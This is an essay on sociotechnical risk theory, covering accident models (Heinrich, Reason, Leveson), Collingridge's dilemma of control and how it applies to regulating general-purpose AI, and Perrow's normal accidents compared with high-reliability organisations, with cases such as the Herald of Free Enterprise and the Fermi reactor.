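# Sociotechnical risk theory: how failures arise from the design, use and control of technical systems

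## Sociotechnical systems and how accidents in them used to be explained

Sociotechnical risk theory is a branch of safety research that explains accidents by how machines, people, companies and regulators interact. Psychologists, sociologists and engineers have developed it since the late 1970s, largely in response to disasters in chemical plants, nuclear power stations, ships and spacecraft. They try to explain why systems with many safeguards, run by competent people, still fail badly.

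A standard case is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ferry capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. This explanation is true, but *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, adds several other factors. The first officer normally stayed to see the doors shut, but he had gone up to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit this type of ship, so the crew had filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow to it. The car deck had no dividers, because dividers slow down loading. Each of these arrangements had a sensible reason, and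 different people had made them at different times.

### Some terms

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and regulators that design, run and oversee it. A bus service, for example, includes drivers, mechanics, a timetable, a licensing office and traffic law as well as the buses. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew such systems as a series of levels, with government at the top, then regulators and industry associations, then the company, its managers and its staff, and at the bottom the physical process that can hurt someone. Jens Rasmussen, who had spent decades studying industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, complained that a different academic discipline studied each level while hardly anyone studied how the levels affected one another.

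A loss is any harm that the people concerned count as unacceptable, such as a death, a burnt-out kitchen or a lost spacecraft. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Bald tyres, for example, are a hazard because they can put a car in a ditch in a downpour, even if they cause no trouble on a dry road. One of the *Herald*'s sister ships had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with her bow doors open a few years earlier, and that hazard did not lead to a loss.

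Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, while reliability is the probability that a thing does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. People often confuse the two. In an example from *Engineering a Safer World*, a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes were reliable because they worked as designed, but the car still crashed. A lift that stops between floors every other week is unreliable, but its passengers are unhurt if it locks in place whenever something goes wrong. Reliability is a property of a part, and an engineer can test it on a bench. But as Leveson points out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), one cannot tell whether a valve is safe without knowing which plant it is in.

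### Feedback control

Several of the newer theories borrow their vocabulary from control engineering, and a household thermostat illustrates nearly all of it. There is a goal (20 degrees), a process (the room's temperature, which also changes for reasons other than the heating), a measurement (the thermometer reading) and an action (switching the boiler on or off). The thermostat compares the measurement with the goal, acts, measures again and corrects. Engineers call this feedback control, or closed-loop control, because the result of each action returns to the controller.

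A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it runs from six to eight every morning whatever the temperature. If somebody leaves a window open, the timer does not compensate as a thermostat would. Open-loop control is cheap, and it is adequate while conditions stay as the person who set it expected.

A closed loop can fail even when every component works. If the thermometer hangs in sunlight, the house stays cold. If it is at the far end of a long corridor, the boiler always reacts late to both cold and heat. Organisations have the same weaknesses. A safety rule that head office issues but never checks is like a heating timer, because it operates without feedback. Incident reports that take two years to reach the regulator are like the thermometer in the corridor. Rasmussen worried about this kind of delay because management was changing more slowly than technology, and law more slowly still.

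### The older explanations at their best

The oldest formal account of accidents treats them as a chain of events. H. W. Heinrich, in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), pictured five dominoes in a row: social environment and ancestry, fault of the person, unsafe act or mechanical hazard, accident, and injury. The first two labels are now outdated, but Heinrich gave engineers good practical advice, which was to concentrate on whatever came immediately before the accident. General attention to unguarded blades and belts in that period greatly reduced workplace injuries.

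The chain of events remains an excellent tool for explaining purely physical failures. In a pressurised tank, for example, moisture can corrode and weaken the metal until the tank bursts at its normal working pressure and fragments hit people and equipment. Engineers can act on every link by coating the steel, making it thicker, fitting a diaphragm that gives way before the tank does, lowering the pressure as the tank ages, or putting mesh screens around it. *Engineering a Safer World* grants that the chain works well for such a case, though the rest of the book argues against this way of thinking.

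Root-cause analysis adds a point at which to stop tracing causes. A draft NASA procedure quoted in the same book defines the root cause as, roughly, the first link in the chain that somebody could have controlled through policy, practice or procedure. This definition is attractive because an investigation has to end with something that someone can do.

Very often the chain of causes leads back to a person, and people explain the accident as human error. The best version of this idea comes from the British psychologist James Reason. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces his career. In the early 1970s Reason was making tea while his cat howled for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. He noticed that the mistake was far from random, since he had been doing two similar tasks at once and had swapped parts of them. He later defined error as the failure of a planned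 sequence of actions to reach its intended outcome, when the failure is not due to chance. He separated slips and lapses (a good plan, badly carried out) from mistakes (a bad plan) and from violations (deliberate departures from a rule). Human error is a far more useful idea than carelessness because, if errors have patterns, designers can anticipate them.

Reason himself came to think that most organisations used it badly. In *Human error*, a short article for doctors, Reason (2000) says that blaming an individual appeals to people because it is emotionally satisfying, suits managers and, at least in Britain, is legally convenient. But different people tend to make the same error in the same circumstances, so replacing the person leaves those circumstances unchanged. He cites a finding that assessors judged about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance to be blameless.

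Reason's alternative, the Swiss cheese model, became the most popular picture in the field. It began on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes and Reason added holes. Rob Lee later suggested the comparison to cheese. Each slice is a layer of defence, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown, an alert nurse or a checklist, and has holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice normally does no harm because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident can happen only when holes in many slices line up.

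The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the process, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers have built in, sometimes through reasonable decisions. Examples are understaffing and an alarm that nobody trusts. These conditions can lie dormant for years. Reason compared them to pathogens resident in a body and concluded that people who look for them can find them before an accident, even though nobody can foresee the particular slip that a tired operator will make.

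The model explains why bad accidents in well-defended systems are rare. Suppose there are four layers, each failing once in a hundred occasions and independently of the rest. All four then fail together with probability

$$0.01^4 = 10^{-8},$$

or once in a hundred million occasions. It also suggests what to look for when accidents come more often than that, because the sum depends on the word "independently". One round of budget cuts can thin out the maintenance, the training and the night shift together. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, makes a similar point in the model's defence: major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be there were not, and asking why leads to the organisation.

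Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, was answering Leveson's charge that Reason's Swiss cheese model merely reinvented Heinrich's dominoes, and he seems clearly right to reject it. The fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the last, whereas a hole in one slice is only a necessary condition, or "but-for" cause, without which the accident would not have happened. More importantly, Hopkins concedes that any accident has infinitely many but-for causes (the victim could have stayed at home that day), and he recommends attending to those that somebody is able to control. This is sensible and very close to the NASA rule for finding a root cause, but it leaves open who decides what counts as controllable.

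### Three complaints

Investigators choose where to stop tracing an accident's causes. *Engineering a Safer World* lists the usual reasons for stopping: the event looks familiar, a remedy is available, the information runs out, or going further would embarrass someone. Rasmussen adds that it is hard to trace causes back "through" a human being, so investigators tend to stop at the operator.

The choice of where to stop tracing an accident's causes can lead to more deaths. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the passenger floor collapsed onto the control cables that ran through it. The pilot had taught himself to fly the aircraft on its engines alone, and he landed it with everyone alive. Investigators at the US aviation regulator and engineers at the subcontractor that had designed the fuselage both recommended design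 changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and settled for a fix that would stop handlers from forcing it. Yet the door could look properly shut from outside when it was not, and the cockpit warning could fail. In March 1974 the cargo door of a fully loaded Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor again collapsed onto the cables, and 346 people died. A handler's action did contribute to both accidents, but by stopping its explanation there, McDonnell Douglas left the floor and cables unchanged.

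The next complaint concerns rules. Rasmussen explained that nobody can follow them to the letter, because whoever writes an instruction has one task in mind, while the worker has several under way and faces local conditions the writer never saw. Studies show that even nuclear power operators, whose work is tightly constrained, modify their instructions, usually for good reasons given the workload. Civil servants can cause disruption without a strike by following every rule exactly. After any accident, an investigator can find somebody who broke a rule, because people break rules on uneventful days too. Rasmussen was therefore not surprised that accident reviews name human error as a determining factor in 70–80% of cases. The figure may reflect how reviewers search as much as how accidents happen.

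Knowing the outcome makes this worse. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how likely or foreseeable an event was once people know how it turned out. Psychologists distinguish three effects: a distorted memory of one's earlier judgement, a sense that the event was bound to happen, and a sense of having known it all along. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* presents evidence that these can occur independently. The bias was moderate in one experiment, reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, where participants rated the actual outcome about 61% likely under hindsight instructions and about 50% likely under foresight instructions.

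It is less clear whether people can correct for hindsight bias. *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* reports that one school regards the bias as automatic, so that it persists even after an explicit warning. But in the experiment just mentioned, the figure for participants who had already judged knowing the outcome fell from 59% to 49% when the experimenters asked them to judge again as if they didn't know it. A simple instruction would probably help accident investigators less, because they spend months immersed in the one sequence of events that ended badly.

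The last complaint is the most damaging to the older models, because it concerns accidents in which nothing breaks. Leveson's main example is a computer-controlled batch chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A sensor happened to report low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the atmosphere through the relief valve, although the sensor, the software and the valve had all met their specifications.

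NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in the same way. Its legs produced a burst of false signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. Following its specification, the software treated the signals as a sign of touchdown and shut off the engines.

Both of these can be classed as latent conditions, a category in which Reason included design deficiencies, so the Swiss cheese model can accommodate the reactor case after the event. But the model gives an engineer little help in finding the flaw beforehand, because inspecting each slice for holes would have shown a sound sensor and a correct program. Adding another slice does not always improve safety either. Leveson cites flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software to guard against software errors. Every software problem found in the tests came from the system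 that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

Four authors in particular took up the question. Rasmussen asked in 1997 what makes ordinary work shift towards the limits of safety under pressure to reduce cost and effort, a movement he called migration. Leveson asked in 2004 why the controls that should have kept a system within safe limits did not do so, and built her accident model, STAMP, around the answer. Sidney Dekker, in *Drift into Failure* (2011), asked how a series of small decisions that each looked reasonable can lead an organisation to disaster. David Collingridge wrote about society's choice of technologies and hardly about accidents. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he asked how anyone can control a technology whose harms become known only when it is already hard to change, a problem he called the dilemma of control.

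## Why a technology is hardest to change once its effects are known

David Collingridge, who worked in Britain on the politics of science and technology from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, began *The Social Control of Technology* with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know that it has, or will have, such effects, and they must be able to change it in a way that avoids them. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains the resulting dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive.

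His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the car's design and how people used it, but nobody could have foreseen the polluted air, the lead in petrol, the drain on oil reserves or the changes in social life. Today these effects are well known and very hard to do much about.

Collingridge wrote that control was difficult and "not rarely impossible", which is weaker than saying that it always fails. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) note in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that he never quite specified what counts as early and what as late. This matters because many technologies are somewhere in between.

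### Deciding under ignorance

One way out of the dilemma is to predict better. A planner could list a technology's possible outcomes, give each a probability and a value, and choose the option with the best average value. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) still recommends something similar, treating early prediction of possible futures as one escape from the dilemma and flexible regulation as another.

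Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to predict a new technology's effects. Decision theorists, among them Roy and Zeckhauser (2015) in *Grappling with Ignorance*, distinguish between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk, because the odds are known. Someone who can list the possible outcomes but doesn't know their odds faces uncertainty. Someone who can't list all the possible outcomes faces ignorance. An engineer in 1908, for example, could not have put a probability on harm from leaded petrol, because nobody was yet adding lead to petrol.

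Collingridge argued against people he called justificationists, who believed that a decision is rational to the extent that its makers can justify it. Horner, who writes on computer ethics, objects to this view on logical grounds, because every choice concerns the future and full information is only ever about the past. Collingridge's alternative applied to decisions the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by exposing errors in its theories and can never prove them true. If nobody can show in advance that a decision is right, it is sensible to keep looking for signs that it is wrong and to stay able to reverse it.

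Collingridge called this property corrigibility. A decision is corrigible if a mistake does little damage, and people can discover the mistake and repair the damage quickly and cheaply. This gives four things to measure. Suppose a town lets a company hire out electric scooters. The monitoring cost is what the town pays to find out whether the scooters are injuring people, for example by collecting hospital records. The error cost is the harm the scooters do if the decision was a mistake. The response time is how long the town takes to repair that harm, and the control cost is what it pays to do so. A one-year permit keeps the response time short and the control cost low, whereas a twenty-year contract with specially built lanes increases both.

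He gave the same advice in two other forms: to choose systems that are easy to control, and to keep future options open. He admitted that all of this usually costs more.

### What makes a mistake hard to correct

Entrenchment is the best-known obstacle. Other technologies, investments and habits develop around a technology, so changing it means changing them too. Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. Petrol cars, for example, are now surrounded by filling stations, repair shops and suburbs where people need a car.

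In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to go no further, and they draw attention to several obstacles that Collingridge described besides entrenchment. One is competition between firms, countries or blocs of countries, which can reduce variety. Once everybody is sure that one technology is the future, rivals compete to make the best version of it and stop exploring alternatives. They also become less willing to hear criticism of it.

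Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners fear a power shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast demand generously. The industry builds enough power stations to meet the forecast. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, and the forecast comes true. The planners seem to have been right, so they forecast generously again. Energy efficiency and small local generators look riskier because planners judge a mistake only by whether supply falls short of the forecast.

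Expert dogmatism makes mistakes harder to discover. Collingridge thought that technical experts tended to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their work. He did not object to scientists acting as advocates, and he expected them to disagree. Problems arise when one side has most of the money, when officials keep key facts secret, or when a few people dominate a field. In the 1930s, for example, Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings led to an incorrect limit for safe exposure.

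Collingridge's last obstacle is scale, which he studied in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on special infrastructure, all of which make correction harder. With a ten-year lead time, nobody learns from the first unit until work on the next ones is well under way. Large units leave few choices between everything and nothing. Capital already spent on construction is lost if the project stops, and special infrastructure is useless for anything else. Large plants may be cheaper to run per unit of output, but society loses more if the decision to build them turns out to be wrong.

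### The price of flexibility

How much is it worth paying to keep a decision corrigible? As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that an electricity company expects to need ten units of new capacity. One large plant would provide all ten for 1,000. Ten small plants would cost 120 each, or 1,200 in all, but the company could build them one at a time and stop after the fourth, having spent 480, if demand fell short. Let $p$ be the probability of a shortfall. The average cost of the small plants is

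$$480p + 1200(1-p) = 1200 - 720p.$$

The large plant costs 1,000 whatever happens, so the small plants are cheaper on average only if $720p$ exceeds 200, that is, if $p$ is above about 28 per cent. If the true figure is 10 per cent, the small plants cost 1,128 on average, and the company has overpaid for its flexibility.

Croy's main objection is that the company cannot tell whether flexibility is worth the money without some idea of $p$, which is a prediction. Collingridge recommended corrigibility because he thought prediction was impossible, but without prediction a developer cannot know how much to spend on corrigibility. A developer cannot spend the whole budget on finding and fixing errors. Saying that mistakes are inevitable does not help, since they may be rare or trivial. Speed also sometimes matters more than corrigibility, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

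Croy also doubts that "keep your options open" means much, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and practically infinitely many always remain. People want good options, and they need some foresight to identify them.

Collingridge's answer, in *Critical Decision Making* (1982), was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how its surroundings will affect it. The example shows what he might have meant. The company has builders' quotations for all three costs, so it can work out how bad each mistake would be. If it builds the large plant and demand falls short, it has spent 520 more than it needed to. If it builds the small plants and the demand arrives, it has overspent by 200. A company that wants to minimize its largest possible regret will choose the small plants, and it needs no probabilities to do so. *Control in Crisis*,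 an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a current tradition of such planning, called decision-making under deep uncertainty, whose practitioners start from ignorance that nobody can remove.

The company may not need an exact probability either. It only has to know which side of 28 per cent it is on, and Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted people to learn from past decisions of the same kind. If half of all such forecasts had been too high, that would settle the matter. (The hedging circle is awkward here, though. Where building has created its own demand, the record will make past forecasts look better than they were.)

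I think this reply works as long as people know what kind of mistake they might be making.

 

The electricity company knows that it might build too much and can estimate what that would cost. In 1908, neither the engineer nor anyone else could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because neither the idea nor the instruments existed. For such cases, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they fail. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it does not specify how much extra to pay, so Croy's objection stands on this point.

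Croy's proposal is more modest than Collingridge's. He argues that some of the alternatives under development should always be corrigible, but that not all of them need to be. With no knowledge of their effects, developers might as well choose at random. With a little knowledge, it makes sense to try a variety of things, and the case for one path over another gets stronger as knowledge grows. For most technologies, developers have some knowledge, but not enough to be certain. The electric car was new in some sense in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. Applying the idea to computers in schools, Croy wanted developers to put as much effort into programs that inform a teacher's decisions as into programs that replace them, because a teacher can adapt when something unexpected happens.

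### Who decides that something is a mistake

The argument so far has assumed that somebody notices a mistake and has the authority to correct it. Genus and Stirling think Collingridge's work is least developed on this point. He wanted decisions to emerge from bargaining between interest groups, each with a veto, but he did not explain how to determine in advance whom a technology would affect, and so who should get a veto. In 1908, for example, the people who would later breathe the exhaust fumes were not an interest group.

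Collingridge also did not explain how weaker groups could make their veto effective against a large company or a ministry. Genus and Stirling also think he wrote too little about institutions, the lasting rules and practices through which societies make such decisions, although they grant that he was well aware of them. They add that he favoured small steps, while a problem such as climate change seems to call for large and urgent ones.

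These criticisms change the dilemma. A technology can be easy to correct in principle and still stay as it is, because the people harmed by the mistake are not the ones who could correct it. Liebert and Schmidt raise a separate concern that strict use of Collingridge's criteria might stop people from developing new technologies at all.

### How societies have coped

Regulators succeed more often than they would if the dilemma were as strict as it sounds. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) examines about forty years of environmental and safety regulation to see when they succeed. Parson agrees that knowledge and control tend to conflict, but finds that the strength of the conflict varies a great deal.

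This problem is least severe when a new technology does harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine still burns fuel and emits gases, and chemists can work out what those gases will do. Even in these cases, regulators usually start late. They let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they made manufacturers clean them up. But they do catch up, and Parson counts this as success if the environment can tolerate the delay.

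In civil aviation and nuclear power, control is strong even though knowledge of the risks is poor. Severe accidents are too rare and complicated for anyone to calculate their probability well. But there are relatively few facilities, competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone objects to strict safety rules. Engineers can therefore build in several layers of protection without knowing exactly which one they will need. Parson cites estimates of about 35 early deaths and 4,000 later ones from the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, compared with 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power stations in the United States in 2010 alone.

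Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma, and Parson's figures only partly refute that. They concern safety, while Collingridge was at least as worried about the cost of reversing a decision, and a reactor that runs for decades without hurting anybody can still be an expensive mistake. Parson also concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge very rare disasters, and that the United States still had no sound solution for its high-level nuclear waste.

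Scientific research is another area of strong control, because public agencies pay for much of it and can stop it. In the 1970s, biologists paused early experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. When Parson wrote, the US had a moratorium on funding work to make lethal influenza viruses more transmissible. Physicists examined whether new particle colliders could cause a catastrophe. Neither the DNA experiments nor the colliders caused a disaster, but Parson admits that luck could explain this.

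Regulators have found it much harder to deal with harm whose mechanism was unknown. Scientists did not explain photochemical smog until the 1950s, or how chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer until the 1970s, and by then the products responsible were in wide use. Harm that depends on people's reactions is difficult too. When cars use less fuel, for instance, people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the saving. The last difficult group is technologies with a single name but no clear boundary, because a rule aimed at the name can cover harmless things and miss dangerous ones. Parson includes artificial intelligence in this group.

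Climate change does not fit the pattern. Scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and Parson blames the supposed scientific controversy mainly on interests opposed to controls. Better knowledge would not have been enough in this case, which supports Genus and Stirling's complaint about power.

Parson proposes acting earlier on weaker evidence and letting regulators tighten or loosen the rules as they learn. Since legislatures are slow, this would mean giving more authority to technical bodies, which Parson acknowledges would weaken democratic accountability. Genus and Stirling would probably find that unacceptable, because they want the public to have more say in such decisions.

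### General-purpose AI

General-purpose AI systems, such as models that write text and computer code on request, have spread very quickly. *Brainrot* (2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people already use generative AI. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), scholars have observed that many of its risks became apparent only after it was widely deployed. Collingridge described this same order of events.

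*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI is becoming entrenched, because organisations keep introducing it into critical infrastructure and other settings where they may recognise the harm only after it has happened. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI also depends on vast physical infrastructure and complex supply chains. These are costly to change once they exist.

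The number of users is a poor measure of entrenchment, however. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can stop tomorrow, but a company that has built its customer service around one model may have to rewrite and retest its software and retrain its staff. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes these systems as infrastructure that serves many sectors and workflows, so a great many companies could be this dependent, but a count of users cannot show how many. Software can also be easier to change than physical infrastructure. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can alter it for all its customers at once, although nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded. The response time therefore depends heavily on how a developer releases a model.

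Others think rules written earlier would have regulated the wrong things. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* notes that recent gains have come partly from further training after the main training run, and from more computation while a model is answering. A rule that applied only to the scale of the main run would have covered neither. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) criticizes technical thresholds in general on the same grounds, and uses the European Union's law on genetically modified organisms as a warning. Rules tied to a particular technique give developers a reason to find another that obeys the text but defeats its purpose. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recommends relying on general law where possible, citing the danger that hasty regulation will lock in early designs.

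Both views can be right, because one is about products and the other is about the wording of rules. A law can also become entrenched once companies have spent money complying with it. Like a power station, a law can be judged by Collingridge's measures of how soon anyone would notice a mistake and how much it would cost to correct.

The European Union has postponed the duties that its AI Act places on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The delay lets legislators correct the rules before companies have adapted to them, but it also gives companies more time to build products that will be expensive to alter when the duties apply. The delay is worthwhile if regulators use it to find out how these systems affect people. Otherwise, regulators will know little more when it ends, and the systems will be harder to change.

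## Accidents from interactions: Perrow and the high-reliability school

While Collingridge asked whether a society can still change a technology once it knows what harm it does, the American sociologist Charles Perrow asked whether people can run some technologies safely even if they try very hard. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania led him to this question. His answer, known as normal accident theory, is that serious accidents in certain systems are rare but unavoidable.

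In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry that sums up the theory, Perrow traces the Three Mile Island accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four, but together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made matters worse. Over half the core melted, and all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

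### Complexity and coupling

A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a chemical plant, for example, waste heat from one stage may warm another, so a fault in one stage can cause trouble somewhere unexpected. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear.

A system is tightly coupled if a disturbance in one part quickly reaches the others. Its steps must follow a fixed order without delay, there is only one way to do the job, and the only spare capacity is what the designers provided. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order or improvise a substitute.

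Perrow classified systems by both properties:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

A dam is easy to understand, but when one part fails, nobody can stop the rest from failing too. The parts of a university often interact in unexpected ways, but a colleague can fill in for an absent lecturer and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Perrow grouped chemical plants, aircraft, space missions and nuclear weapons with nuclear power plants.

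His argument starts from the fact that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail now and then. Engineers can prepare for each failure separately, but they cannot prepare for every combination. A plant with only 100 parts has

$$\binom{100}{4} = 3{,}921{,}225$$

possible sets of four failures. In a linear system nearly all of these sets are no worse than four separate faults, because the parts concerned hardly affect one another. In an interactively complex system, nobody knows which sets are dangerous.

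In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads while the operators are still working out what is happening. The usual remedy is to add alarms, backups and automatic shutdowns, but these can also fail and interact with other parts, and people who trust them may take more risks. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped to produce the Chernobyl meltdown.

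A tightly coupled system needs central command, because responses must be fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. If the system is also interactively complex, its operators need freedom to act on their own judgement, because only they are close enough to make sense of several small, unusual failures. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to provide both. He wanted society to abandon, sharply scale back or completely redesign any technology whose accidents could kill hundreds of people at once.

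### The Fermi reactor

The Enrico Fermi plant in Michigan used liquid sodium to cool its reactor. In October 1966, some of its fuel melted because of a part that engineers had added for safety. Lochbaum (2013), in *Meltdown Proof*, explains that late in construction the engineers had screwed zirconium plates onto a steel cone beneath the core. If the sodium stopped flowing and the core melted, the plates would help spread the molten material so it could cool.

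Two of the plates came loose, probably because the flowing sodium tore them from their screws. One blocked about 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies. When the operators raised the power on 5 October, nearly 40% of one assembly melted and about 25% of the other. According to the US nuclear regulator's page *Fermi – Unit 1*, radiation monitors sounded the alarm, the operators shut the reactor down by hand, and there was no abnormal release to the environment. The reactor restarted three years and nine months later without the plates. Engineers had concluded that the plates had never been needed, because a complete loss of flow was impossible.

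The cause was hard to find even afterwards. Costello (1969), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, reports that engineers removed one loose plate in March 1968 and believed that the others were still in place. That November they drained the sodium, looked inside with a borescope and found that a second plate had come off. It was flatter than the first and so more likely to have blocked the flow.

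The Fermi accident is good evidence for Perrow's claim that safeguards can create new kinds of accident, but weaker evidence that such accidents are unavoidable. In June 1966 the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20 to 25% hotter than expected, and in August it was 40 to 47% hotter than elsewhere in the core. The staff swapped fuel assemblies around and carried on. The coupling was tight on the day of the accident, but the staff had had months to investigate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, adds that a reactor in California had had almost the same accident seven years earlier.

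### Organisations that hardly ever fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that could easily have had disasters but had not. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts looks back on thirty years of this work and names the first three cases: the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California.

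Aircraft carriers were the most surprising case. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report that one officer told them to imagine San Francisco Airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, aircraft taking off and landing at the same time, and a crew of 20-year-olds. A carrier's crew changes almost entirely about every forty months.

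The researchers thought this turnover helped. Nobody has written down how all the jobs on a carrier fit together, so newcomers have to learn on board. Nearly everyone is teaching one person while learning from another, and the newcomers' questions keep experienced crew members from becoming careless. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's preparation period to save money, the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. Air traffic control, however, relied on long training, careful selection and stable teams, so high turnover is unlikely to help everywhere.

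Authority on an aircraft carrier does not always follow rank. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck has a duty to stop flight operations if they see certain dangers. Sailors who do so are not punished if they are wrong, and are often publicly congratulated if they are right. Decisions follow the hierarchy in routine work but pass to whoever has the expertise in an emergency. The Berkeley group therefore believed it had found organisations that were both centralised and decentralised, a combination Perrow had thought might be impossible.

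The group also attributed much of the reliability to redundancy. A second crew member watches what the first one does, and at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. La Porte and a colleague, Paula Consolini, reported that leaders prioritized both safety and performance and that everybody agreed on these goals. Because a single error could be fatal, staff learned from stories, simulations and imagined accidents as well as from experience. Weick and others later described the right attitude as a preoccupation with failure, together with habits such as distrusting simple explanations and deferring to expertise.

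### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories by studying the safety of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because few organisations have a stronger reason to prevent accidents, and no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. In *The limits of safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to document a series of close calls, some previously unknown. He concluded that backup systems, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not made the arsenal safe.

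A conference abstract of the research, also called *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons. Adding safety devices to a complex organisation often creates hidden common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several devices at once. When one system fails, tight coupling makes others fail quickly. The people involved also have their own interests, which limit what they learn from accidents, and Sagan found cover-ups.

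But a near miss can support either theory. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) observes that one reader of Sagan's cases will see luck, while another will see defences that worked. Sagan's findings about learning are harder for the Berkeley group to answer, because if people hid incidents or drew the wrong lessons from them, open and constant learning cannot be what prevented a detonation.

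### The engineers' objections

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise both theories from an engineer's point of view in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They accept Perrow's case against redundancy and cite the Fermi reactor accident in support, though they wrongly say the reactor was permanently disabled. Backups protect against independent, random failures, but many accidents have other causes. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami, for example, lost oil pressure in all three engines because its mechanics had left the sealing rings off every engine's oil plugs.

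They object that Perrow considers no engineering remedy except redundancy, and so concludes too quickly that accidents are inevitable. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, decouple the parts, or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires. These methods are often cheaper than redundancy and can make a system simpler. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident to protect against it, since a ship needs lifeboats whatever makes it sink.

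This is unfair to Perrow, at least as a description of his encyclopedia entry, where he calls for redesign and decoupling. He also says that most systems have become more linear or more loosely coupled over time. Jet engines, for example, are simpler than piston engines. He suggests moving the storage pools for spent nuclear fuel away from the reactors.

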